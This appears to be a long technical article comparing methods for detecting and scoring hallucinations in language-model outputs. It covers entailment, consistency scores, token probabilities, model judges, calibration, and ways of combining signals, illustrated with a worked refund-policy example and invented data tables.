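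On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score and 0.28 for BERTScore. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reword the text much more heavily, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17. This was still higher than for the other scores they tried, but too low to trust a QAGS verdict on any one summary.

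The main weakness was the model that answered the questions. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions from the BBC summaries and found that the model had answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article. In another 8%, the answers from the article and the summary were both correct but shared too few words to match. One question asked where some mummified birds came from, and "six separate catacombs" scored zero against "ancient Egypt". A current language model would presumably make far fewer such mistakes than the 2020 model. But when Wang and colleagues tried a stronger answering model, agreement with people did not improve, so better question answering alone may not solve the problem.

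A check built on names and noun phrases may produce no question about a change from "may" to "will" or a missing "not". Asking more questions helps: in Wang and colleagues' tests on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the correlation rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. But 20 questions require 40 answers per summary, in addition to generating the questions, and the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) criticises the method for needing so much computation.

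### Entailment of single claims

An entailment check skips the questions. The evaluator splits the output into sentences or single claims, and an entailment model estimates the probability that the source supports each one. Sinha's version works on sentences and can use several source documents. Written as a support score, it is:

$$\text{support} = \min_{j} \; \max_{d} \; P(\text{document } d \text{ entails sentence } r_j)$$

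Each sentence gets the score of the document that supports it best, and the whole output gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. This matches the strict labelling rule, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. Averaging the sentence scores instead could give a long answer a high score even if it contained an unsupported claim.

The refund answer contains four claims. A competent entailment model should label three of them as supported by the policy and "your refund will take 40 days" as contradicted by it. Splitting the middle sentence matters because it combines a true claim about checking with the false one about timing. But claims can lose their meaning when separated from their context. The evaluator can't check "It takes 40 days" without first replacing "it" with "the refund".

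Taking the best single document also misses support that is spread across documents. Suppose one page gives 14 days for refunds and another adds seven days over the holidays. An answer of 21 days for a holiday refund is correct, but neither page entails it alone, so the check would raise a false alarm. Entailment also erred toward false alarms when labellers compared full sentences with very short references.

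Entailment models can also fail on subtle errors. On HaluEval, Sinha's sentence-level check flagged every sound answer, just as embedding similarity did. Sinha attributes this to a basic limit of methods that measure closeness in meaning. That conclusion seems too strong, since two entailment models, combined and calibrated differently, caught 93% of the hallucinations with false alarms on 57% of sound answers. This is still a poor result, but it suggests that the choice and use of the model matter a good deal. Computation grows with the number of claims times the number of documents, though each comparison uses a small model.

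### Consistency scores

For a consistency score, the evaluator draws *m* more answers to the same prompt and compares them with the original. The evaluator must set the model's temperature above zero so that its word choices can vary. Otherwise, the answers would be nearly identical and the score would be high whether or not the original was hallucinated.

The comparison can use exact matching, embeddings, BERTScore or an entailment model. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, give a formula for the entailment version, non-contradiction probability:

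$$\text{NCP} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the original answer and answer *j* contradict each other, averaged over the two orders in which the entailment model can read them. In the refund example, the evaluator draws nine more answers. Eight repeat the 40 days, with a contradiction probability of 0.05 each, and one gives the correct 14 days, with a probability of 0.95. The score is (8 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 9 = 0.85. The model made the same mistake in nine of its ten answers, perhaps because it learned the figure from an old web page, so the one correct answer lowers the score.

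SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, looks at the original answer sentence by sentence. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of detection methods, implement one version with an entailment model. They average the probability that the *K* sampled answers contradict a sentence, then keep the result for the worst sentence:

$$\text{risk} = \max_{j} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{sample } k \text{ contradicts sentence } j)$$

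This stops several safe sentences from hiding a doubtful one, which can happen when a model compares whole answers. It doesn't help with the refund answer, because the probabilities above would give the sentence about the 40 days a risk of just 0.15.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. An entailment model puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. If *P(C)* is the share of answers in cluster *C*, the entropy is:

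$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C) \ln P(C)$$

The ten refund answers form a cluster of nine (40 days) and a cluster of one (14 days), so the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. The largest possible value, when all ten answers differ, is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Bouchard and Chauhan turn entropy into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which here gives 0.86. If the model had been guessing, the answers might have formed clusters of four, three, two and one. Entropy would then be 1.28 and the score 0.44, low enough to suggest a possible hallucination.

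Both methods give a wrong answer a score of about 0.85. Drawing more samples would not help, because the methods estimate the model's confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is true.

Consistency scores can also flag answers that contain no hallucination. For example, a model asked to recommend a novel could give ten different answers that are all good. With long answers, one extra detail can stop two texts from entailing each other and split a cluster whose members agree on everything important. The scores also take a lot of compute, because checking each answer requires generating several more and comparing them all.

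### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. If the evaluator can obtain these probabilities, they provide a signal from the original answer alone, with almost no extra computation. But many commercial services don't release them.

Bouchard and Chauhan use two versions. For an answer of *L* tokens with probabilities *p<sub>t</sub>*, they take either the geometric mean or the minimum:

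$$\text{mean} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t \right)^{1/L} \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_{t} \; p_t$$

Taking the *L*th root stops long answers from scoring badly just because their scores are products of more probabilities. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so it ranks answers in the reverse order.

Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens with probability 0.95 and a number with probability 0.20. The geometric mean is still high, at 0.81, while the minimum is 0.20 and identifies the number as the least likely token. But the least likely token can also be a harmless word that had many good alternatives, so a low minimum doesn't always mean that the model was unsure of a fact. And a model that has learned the wrong refund period may well give "40" a high probability, so this signal can miss errors the model has learned, which is also the main weakness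 of consistency scores.

### Model judges

The simplest judge is a model that is given the question and the answer and told to reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". Bouchard and Chauhan convert these replies to 1, 0 and 0.5. With only three values, many answers get the same score and can't be ranked against each other. Other versions ask the judge for a confidence between 0 and 1, or use the probability it assigns to the word "Correct".

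The errors the judge can catch depend on what is in the prompt. If the prompt includes the refund policy, a capable judge only has to detect that 14 and 40 differ. Without the policy, it can at best assess whether 40 days is plausible, since a company's internal rules may not be public. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, it may also repeat the mistake when judging.

On HaluEval, Sinha's judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. It wrongly flagged only 7% of sound answers, far fewer than the similarity and entailment methods did, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, while those methods used thresholds designed to catch 95%. Sinha estimates that embedding similarity would still flag about 78% of sound answers if it caught only as many hallucinations as the judge did. The judge was clearly better on this dataset, but not nearly good enough to use alone.

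Bouchard and Chauhan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long since replaced, on six sets of questions without any source. Consistency scores and token probabilities generally did better than the judges. On SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic word problems, the best judge of Gemini's answers had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for the semantic entropy score. The two studies are compatible, because these judges were weak models that had to rely on their own knowledge. Bouchard and Chauhan suggest that newer judges might do better.

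A judge needs one extra call per answer, which takes less compute than sampling ten answers but more than computing a similarity score. Larger judges and longer sources take more compute.

### How single detectors compare across tasks

Published results for different detectors are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, questions and labels. OpenHalDet, released in June 2026, tests 16 methods on the same responses. Li and colleagues generated these responses by giving prompts from 17 datasets to four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). Newer generations have replaced all four models.

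The table shows the AUROC of six methods on Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own answer. MIND is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it generates text. "With documents" refers to answers based on supplied material.

| Method | Questions | With documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
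|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

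No method is best on every task. MIND scores highest on four of the six tasks but is close to chance on code, and self-evaluation is good at maths but nearly useless on answers based on documents. Every method does poorly on summaries. Scores can also differ widely within a task. Self-evaluation's 0.82 for maths is the average of an almost perfect score on SVAMP and 0.64 on GSM8K, a set of longer word problems.

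Perplexity works surprisingly well for how little compute it takes. Averaged over all the datasets, it outperformed both versions of SelfCheckGPT on three of the four models. In a separate timing test on Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 answers, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took over seven minutes, mostly to generate five extra answers per prompt. Evaluators who can get token probabilities should probably try them before generating repeated samples.

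A larger model did not make consistency scores more useful. In Li and colleagues' benchmark of seven datasets, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 on TriviaQA's trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.72 with Llama-3.3-70B. Self-evaluation hardly changed, going from 0.88 to 0.86. One possible explanation is that a larger model guesses less, so it repeats a larger share of its remaining errors. The benchmark doesn't test this, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

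Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' study than in Bouchard and Chauhan's, scoring between 0.50 and 0.69 on SVAMP across the four main models, compared with 0.88. Li and colleagues drew five samples rather than 15 and used a different entailment model. They also asked for step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and two solutions that reach the same number by different routes may not entail each other. The low scores may therefore be due as much to how they computed semantic entropy as to the idea behind it.

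There are several reasons to read the benchmark's numbers cautiously. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels by comparing each response with reference answers, so the results partly measure how well each method agrees with an old model judge. MIND has an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from each dataset, whereas perplexity and the consistency scores had no training. Li and colleagues also used the test labels to decide whether a high or low score should count as a sign of hallucination. A signal that ranked answers slightly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.45, would therefore appear as 0.55, so scores just above 0.5 are even less impressive than they look.

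Some of the test sets are tiny. For Llama-3.2-3B, the coding dataset HumanEval left only 33 responses to score, and the 95% confidence interval for MIND's AUROC ran from 0.45 to 0.87. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 responses, the interval ran from 0.85 to 0.88.

OpenHalDet also leaves out similarity to a source, question-answering checks, entailment against a source and judges other than the model itself. It can help an evaluator choose among signals for a system with no documents to check against. The refund assistant's error is likely to show up only when its answer is compared with the policy, so the evaluator would have to test the source-based signals on the company's own labelled answers.

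## Putting signals on one scale and choosing weights

The refund answer scored 0.92 for similarity, 0.40 on the question-answering check and 0.85 for consistency. The average of 0.72 is hard to interpret because the three scores are less comparable than their shared 0-to-1 range suggests. A similarity of 0.92 is ordinary for this assistant, since the same answer with the right number might score only 0.93. A question-answering score of 0.40 is unusually low.

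The spread of the scores matters too. Suppose similarity typically varies by 0.02 between answers and the question-answering score by 0.20. In an average with equal weights, the question-answering score then has about ten times as much influence on the order of the answers. That happens to help here because the question-answering score is the better signal, but with other signals the larger spread could favour the worse one.

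### Rescaling and calibration

Higher values first have to mean the same thing for every signal. Perplexity and semantic entropy rise as an answer becomes more doubtful, so the evaluator has to reverse their scales. Bouchard and Chauhan convert every signal to a confidence between 0 and 1, where higher is better. In one version of their judge, the model gives a rating from 0 to 100, which they divide by 100.

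If the scores crowd into a narrow range, the evaluator can stretch them:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

If the lowest similarity in the sample is 0.80 and the highest is 0.97, the refund answer's 0.92 becomes 0.71. But a single odd answer with a similarity of 0.30 would raise it to 0.93. Stretching also applies equally to good and bad signals, and widening the range of a weak one such as similarity mostly gives noise more weight in the average.

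Calibration uses human labels to find out what each score is worth. The logistic method, also known as Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score *s* into a probability that the answer is sound:

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

The labels determine *a* and *b*. A large *a* means that the probability rises steeply with the score. If a signal is useless, *a* will be close to zero and every answer will get a probability close to the overall share of sound answers.

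Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability that the answer is sound. It starts with the share of sound answers at each score. Wherever a score has a lower share than the score below it, the method pools the two groups and gives both the pooled share. It repeats this until the shares no longer fall as the score rises.

The table shows the results of applying both methods to the question-answering scores of the 200 labelled answers, 170 of which are sound. The best-fitting logistic curve has *a* = 5.61 and *b* = −2.72.

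| Score (invented data) | Answers | Sound | Share sound | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 65 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The methods disagree most at a score of 0.6, where only 4 of 10 answers are sound. The logistic method gives 0.66 because it fits a smooth curve to all the scores and treats the low share here as chance variation. The isotonic method stays closer to the data, but it pools 0.4 with 0.6 and so no longer ranks one above the other. Ten answers are too few to show which method is right, since the true share at 0.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. With a few hundred labels, the logistic method is usually safer because it estimates only two numbers. With thousands, the isotonic method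 can follow a curve that isn't S-shaped.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the observed shares. The evaluator groups answers with similar scores and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, \left| \text{share sound}_g - \text{average score}_g \right|$$

In the example, the ECE is 0.065 for the raw scores, 0.026 after logistic calibration and exactly 0 after isotonic calibration. Isotonic calibration always has an ECE of 0 on the answers used to fit it, because it copies their observed shares. A fair test needs labelled answers that were not used in the fitting.

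### Rules for combining the scores

Most of the simple rules are versions of a weighted average or a weighted geometric mean. The score from signal *k* is *s<sub>k</sub>*, and its weight is *w<sub>k</sub>*. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

$$\text{average} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k^{\,w_k}$$

Equal weights (*w<sub>k</sub>* = 1/*K*) make sense if the signals are about equally informative and on comparable scales. They require no labels, so they can't overfit. Unequal weights let a better signal count for more, but the evaluator has to know which signal is better. In either case, a high score can make up for a low one, because the average treats a drop of 0.1 in one signal as equally bad whatever the other scores are.

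The geometric mean is lowered more by low scores than the plain average is. If the question-answering score were 0, the plain average of the three refund scores would still be 0.59, while the geometric mean would be 0. This suits signals for which a very low value is strong evidence of a problem. However, one failed computation can also reduce an answer's combined score to 0, so evaluators often replace zeros with a small number such as 0.01.

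The minimum, min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>K</sub>*), goes further, keeping only the lowest score. It works well only if each signal tests something an answer has to get right and low scores are rarely mistaken. Adding a signal can never raise the minimum, so each noisy signal adds false alarms. The evaluation toolkit MLflow has built-in rules for both the mean and the minimum.

In a majority vote, each signal has its own threshold *t<sub>k</sub>*, and the answer passes if more than half the signals do:

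$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[s_k \geq t_k] > \frac{K}{2}$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Voting avoids the problem of different scales, but it treats a narrow failure the same as a severe one. It works best when each signal is right more than half the time and the signals make mistakes on different answers.

The refund answer shows how much the choice can matter. With a threshold of 0.7 throughout, two of these rules miss the wrong number:

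| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.92 + 0.40 + 0.85) / 3 | 0.72 | Passes |
| Majority vote | Two of three scores are at least 0.7 | 2 of 3 | Passes |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | (0.92 × 0.40 × 0.85)<sup>1/3</sup> | 0.68 | Flagged |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.092 + 0.240 + 0.255 | 0.59 | Flagged |
| Minimum | Lowest of the three | 0.40 | Flagged |

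This comparison is a little unfair to the plain average. With equal weights, the geometric mean is never higher than the average, and the minimum is never higher than the geometric mean. At a shared threshold, the minimum therefore flags at least as many answers as the other rules, including sound ones. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.93, 0.60 and 0.95, and the 0.60 is due entirely to unusual wording. Only the minimum would flag it. To compare the rules fairly, an evaluator should set a separate threshold for each rule so that all of them flag the same share of sound answers.

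#### Logistic regression

Logistic regression extends the calibration curve to several signals:

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s_1 + \dots + b_K s_K)}}$$

Logistic regression fits the weights and calibrates the result in one step, so the signals don't need to share a scale beforehand. It assumes that each signal shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an output is sound and the probability that it isn't) by a fixed amount per unit, regardless of the other signals' values. Evaluators usually add a penalty on large coefficients to stop a small sample from producing extreme weights. With this penalty, the scales matter, because a signal with a narrow range needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and so is penalized more.

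Adding log-odds also avoids a problem with averaging separately calibrated signals, which is that uninformative signals pull the average toward the base rate. Suppose logistic calibration turns the refund scores into 0.86, 0.38 and 0.83. The first and third are close to 0.85, the share of all answers that are sound, so they give almost no evidence about this answer. Yet the average of all three is 0.69, only just below the threshold. If the second score were the isotonic value of 0.45, the average would be 0.71 and the answer would pass.

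If the signals are independent among sound answers and among hallucinated ones, the right way to combine the calibrated probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* is to multiply odds. With *p*<sub>0</sub> for the overall share of sound answers:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A signal whose probability equals *p*<sub>0</sub> now contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. The refund answer gets a probability of 0.36, or 0.43 with the isotonic value, both well below the threshold. Real signals are rarely independent, and this formula counts the same evidence twice when two signals overlap. Logistic regression can correct for some of the overlap by giving both signals smaller coefficients.

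#### Tree models

A decision tree splits the answers by a series of thresholds. One tree might flag every answer with a question-answering score below 0.5, and flag the rest only if consistency is also below 0.6. No weighted average can express that rule, because the effect of consistency depends on the other score. A random forest trains *T* trees on random resamples of the labelled answers and averages their predictions *f<sub>t</sub>*. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain, with a step size *η*:

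$$\text{forest: } P = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(s) \qquad \text{boosting: } \ln \frac{P}{1-P} = c + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(s)$$

Here *c* is a starting value, usually the log-odds of the overall share of sound answers. Trees assume little about how the signals relate to the truth, but they need a labelled sample with enough examples of each pattern. This requirement is hard to meet when only 30 of 200 labelled answers are hallucinated.

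In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) compared four ways to combine uncertainty quantification (UQ) scores into one score, or "ensemble": a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. They used answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all since replaced. For short answers, the weighted average usually stopped improving after 100–200 labelled responses and logistic regression after 200–300. The random forest and gradient boosting needed about 300–500.

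Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more labeled data. Its AUROC on Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about rivers fell slightly, from 0.675 to 0.669, as the training set grew. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and recommend logistic regression as the best balance of performance and stability.

The combined scores were also well calibrated. In 29 of 32 model-dataset pairs, the best combination had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any single signal, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Many of the single signals ranked answers reasonably well but were badly calibrated. This difference is expected, because fitting a combination to labels also calibrates it, and the single signals were not fitted to labels. A fairer comparison would have calibrated the single signals too.

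An evaluator planning a sample should estimate how many hallucinations it will contain, as well as how many answers. If half the answers in a test set contain hallucinations, 100 labeled answers will include about 50 hallucinated ones. The refund assistant hallucinates in 15% of its answers, so 100 labeled answers would include about 15, and finding 50 would take roughly 330. Sample sizes that worked on difficult test questions may therefore be too small for a fairly reliable assistant.

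### Tuning the weights on labelled answers

Bouchard and Chauhan keep the weighted average and fit the weights to labelled answers. They require every weight to be zero or more, so a higher score on one signal can never lower the combined score. This makes the result easy to explain, but it also rules out some combinations that logistic regression allows, such as using a negative coefficient to subtract the part of one signal that repeats another.

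They tune for one of two objectives. The first needs no threshold and looks for the weights with the highest AUROC:

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w} \; \text{AUROC}\left( \sum_{k} w_k s_k \right)$$

Tuning for AUROC means choosing weights that rank the correct answer above the hallucinated one in as many pairs as possible. For example, a hypothetical correct answer might score 0.88, 0.80 and 0.45, with low consistency because the model words it differently each time. With equal weights, it averages 0.71 and ranks below the hallucinated refund answer, which averages 0.72. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer ranks higher, scoring 0.70 against 0.59.

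A slight change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order and AUROC unchanged, so gradient-based methods have no slope to follow. Bouchard and Chauhan instead use Optuna, a search program that tries many sets of weights and uses the results to choose the next ones.

The second objective chooses the weights and the threshold *t* together. It maximises F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

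$$(w^{*}, t^{*}) = \arg\max_{w,\,t} \; \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This is the better objective if the evaluator wants a yes-or-no flag, because it focuses on answers near the threshold, while AUROC also depends on the order of answers that no sensible threshold would separate. But F1 depends on which class the evaluator counts as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan count correct answers as positive, so their precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and their recall is the share of correct answers that the score accepts.

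When most answers are sound, treating sound answers as the positive class gives even a useless flag a high F1. In the sample of 200, a flag that never fired would have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. The combined flag from the first section, which caught 24 of the 30 hallucinations, would have an F1 of only 0.93. With hallucinations as the positive class, the combined flag has an F1 of 0.68 and the flag that never fires has an F1 of 0. An evaluator looking for rare hallucinations should therefore tune on F1 with hallucinations as the positive class.

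Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on their six sets of 1,000 questions, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash (both since replaced) in addition to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They tuned the weights on four-fifths of each set and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. According to their published abstract, the tuned average beat the best single signal in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1.

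No one type of signal deserved most of the weight in every comparison. Among the single signals, a consistency score had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 24 comparisons, a model judge in eight and a token-probability score in five. Consistency was close to useless for Gemini 1.5 Flash on two sets of multiple-choice questions, because at least 99% of the repeated answers matched the original exactly. On open-ended questions, the same score might be the most useful one available. Weights tuned on one task may therefore work poorly on a very different one.

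### Fixed weights

Evaluators without labelled answers often use weights from earlier work. CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, the documentation for Bouchard and Chauhan's software, gives default weights from BSDetector, a 2023 method: 0.56 for non-contradiction, as scored by an entailment model, 0.14 for exact matches between repeated answers, and 0.30 for the model's judgment of its own answer. The first two signals measure consistency, which therefore gets 70% of the total. If users choose their own signals but don't tune the weights, the software weights the signals equally.

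These defaults would not catch the refund error. If non-contradiction is 0.85, eight of nine repeated answers match exactly and the model rates its answer as certainly correct, the combined score is 0.90. None of the three signals compares the answer with the policy, so no choice of weights would help.

HalluScore shows the risk of fixed formulas more clearly. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) introduced the metric as a weighted geometric mean of factual accuracy, semantic coherence and fabrication rate. It is unrelated to the question-answering benchmark of the same name. Its correlation with expert judgments was only 0.41, so a straight line through the scores would account for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in those judgments. The correlation was statistically significant, but that is only evidence that it isn't zero.

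One possible reason is the choice of signals. A false answer can be coherent, so a coherence score may raise the total while adding little evidence about hallucination. The same study compared six detection methods on answers from four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, which newer generations have replaced. The best method, based on an entailment model, had an AUROC of 0.88, and the next best had 0.66. When one signal is that much better, a formula that gives the others large fixed weights could easily do worse than the best signal alone. Evaluators should check a borrowed formula against at least a small set of their own labels before relying on it.

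### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each signal is without any human labels. Dawid and Skene published it in 1979 for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answer. For hallucination, it treats each signal as a labeller that either flags an answer or doesn't. The unknowns are the sensitivity *α<sub>k</sub>* and specificity *β<sub>k</sub>* of each signal *k*, and the share *π* of answers that are hallucinated.

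The calculation starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current labels as correct and estimate *π* and each signal's sensitivity and specificity from them.
2. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is hallucinated.

The new probabilities replace the old labels, and the steps repeat until the numbers settle. With *v<sub>k</sub>* = 1 if signal *k* flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, the second step is:

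$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1 - \pi) S}$$

$$H = \prod_k \alpha_k^{v_k} (1 - \alpha_k)^{1 - v_k} \qquad S = \prod_k (1 - \beta_k)^{v_k} \beta_k^{1 - v_k}$$

*H* is the probability of this pattern of flags if the answer is hallucinated, and *S* is its probability if the answer is sound. At a threshold of 0.7, only the question-answering check flags the refund answer. Suppose *π* has settled at 0.15 and the estimates are as follows:

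| Signal (invented estimates) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags the refund answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.30 | 0.90 | No |
| Question-answering check | 0.80 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Consistency score | 0.40 | 0.90 | No |

*H* is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.336 and *S* is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0405. The probability of a hallucination is 59%, even though the answer passes the majority vote. The two signals that didn't flag the answer miss most hallucinations, so the absence of a flag from them is weak evidence compared with the flag from the third signal, which rarely raises false alarms.

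The method needs at least three signals because two give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three yes-or-no signals produce eight patterns of flags, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and *π*). Even with three signals, swapping the labels "hallucinated" and "sound" fits the data equally well, so the evaluator has to assume that most of the signals are better than chance.

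The model also assumes that signals err independently given the true label. Signals that share errors agree more often, which raises their estimated accuracy. More unlabelled data can't correct this.

*Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for scores. Several language models grade the candidate answers, and the method merges the grades by averaging them or with a statistical model that needs no labels. The method is designed to pick the best answer from several models, but that answer can still contain a hallucination, so an evaluator would need a further test to decide whether to flag it.

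### Limiting false alarms with sound outputs only

Hallucinations are often too rare to collect in large numbers, while sound outputs are plentiful. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use only sound outputs to put several signals on one scale. For each signal, they ask how unusual the new score would be among sound outputs. With the scores turned round so that higher means more suspicious, *n* sound outputs for comparison and *m<sub>k</sub>* of them scoring at least as high as the new one on signal *k*, the answer is a conformal p-value:

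$$q_k = \frac{1 + m_k}{1 + n}$$

A small value means that few sound outputs look this suspicious. Because every *q<sub>k</sub>* is a rank among the same sound outputs, the original units no longer matter. The method sorts the *K* values from smallest to largest and flags the output if any of them, in position *j*, satisfies:

$$q_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \varepsilon) \sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

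Here *α* is the highest false-alarm rate the evaluator will accept, and *ε* is a safety margin to account for the limited number of sound outputs. The sum makes the test stricter as the number of signals grows and allows for signals that depend on each other. If the comparison set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays at or below *α* with high probability.

With this protection, adding uninformative signals can make the method miss an error, as in the refund example. In the table of question-answering scores, 6 of the 170 sound answers scored 0.40 or lower, so the p-value is 7/171, or 0.041. Suppose the other two signals, consistency and similarity, are uninformative and have p-values of 0.30 and 0.45, *α* is 0.10 and *ε* is 0.1. The three limits are then 0.017, 0.033 and 0.050, and the answer passes. With the question-answering check alone, the limit would be 0.091 and the method would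 flag the answer. The guarantee doesn't rule out such misses because it covers only false alarms.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the method's average AUROC was 89.4%, compared with 87.2% for both a majority vote and plain averaging. The tests mostly used small models, such as Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which newer generations have replaced. The method held up better than voting or averaging when some signals were poor, though not always. On a set of conversational questions answered by Qwen3-4B, where some signals had degraded badly, two single signals did better than the combination.

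These figures are for prompts, not individual answers. Li and colleagues drew 20 answers to each prompt and usually counted the prompt as sound if at least 18 resembled the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L. This rule is a crude substitute for human labels, but the method still came close to the best single signal on each model when they used Llama-3.1-8B to label the answers instead.

The default comparison set had 1,000 sound prompts, and doubling it raised AUROC by at most 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator would have to check nearly 1,200 random answers from the refund assistant to find 1,000 sound ones, so the method reduces the need for labelled hallucinations more than it reduces the total amount of labelling. The limit on false alarms applies only to outputs like those in the comparison set. If customers start asking about a new product, the wording of sound answers may change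 enough to cause more false alarms than *α* allows.

### Putting labelled examples in a judge's prompt

A handful of labels is too few to fit weights but can still improve a model judge. The evaluator adds some labelled outputs to the judge's prompt, each with its source and a short reason for the label, and asks for a verdict on a new output. It is often easier to show which outputs meet the criterion through these examples than to state it as a rule.

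For the refund assistant, one example might pair a policy that allows 30 days for exchanges with an answer that says 13 days, labelled as a hallucination. Another might pair a policy that mentions "the warehouse team" with an answer that says "our staff", labelled as sound. The second is as important as the first, because a judge given only examples of hallucinations may start to flag harmless rewording.

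FaithJudge, which tests whether summaries and other document-based answers are faithful, chooses its examples more narrowly. Its prompt includes other models' responses to the same source document, with the hallucinations people marked in them. Different models often make errors on the same passage, so these annotations can help the judge find likely errors. This works well for a benchmark that tests each new model on the same documents. It is less useful for a live assistant, because people would have to annotate several responses to a document before the judge could check the next one.

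With 200 labelled answers, an evaluator might put six in the judge's prompt, use 120 to fit the logistic regression that combines the signals, and keep 74 for the final check. The regression can then include the judge's verdict as another signal, and the verdict's coefficient will show how much it adds to the others.

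## What combining gains over the best single signal

A combined score takes more work than a single signal, because someone has to compute every signal and label enough answers to fit the weights. In one large test on short answers, combining signals raised AUROC by about 0.03 on average, from 0.79 to 0.82. The gain is fairly dependable but small, and several studies suggest that building one better signal often helps more.

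### Making the comparison fair

The evaluator should compare the combination with the best single signal on labelled answers that were not used to fit the combination. A weighted average can put all its weight on one signal, so if the search for weights is thorough, the average will never do worse than the best single signal on the data used for the search.

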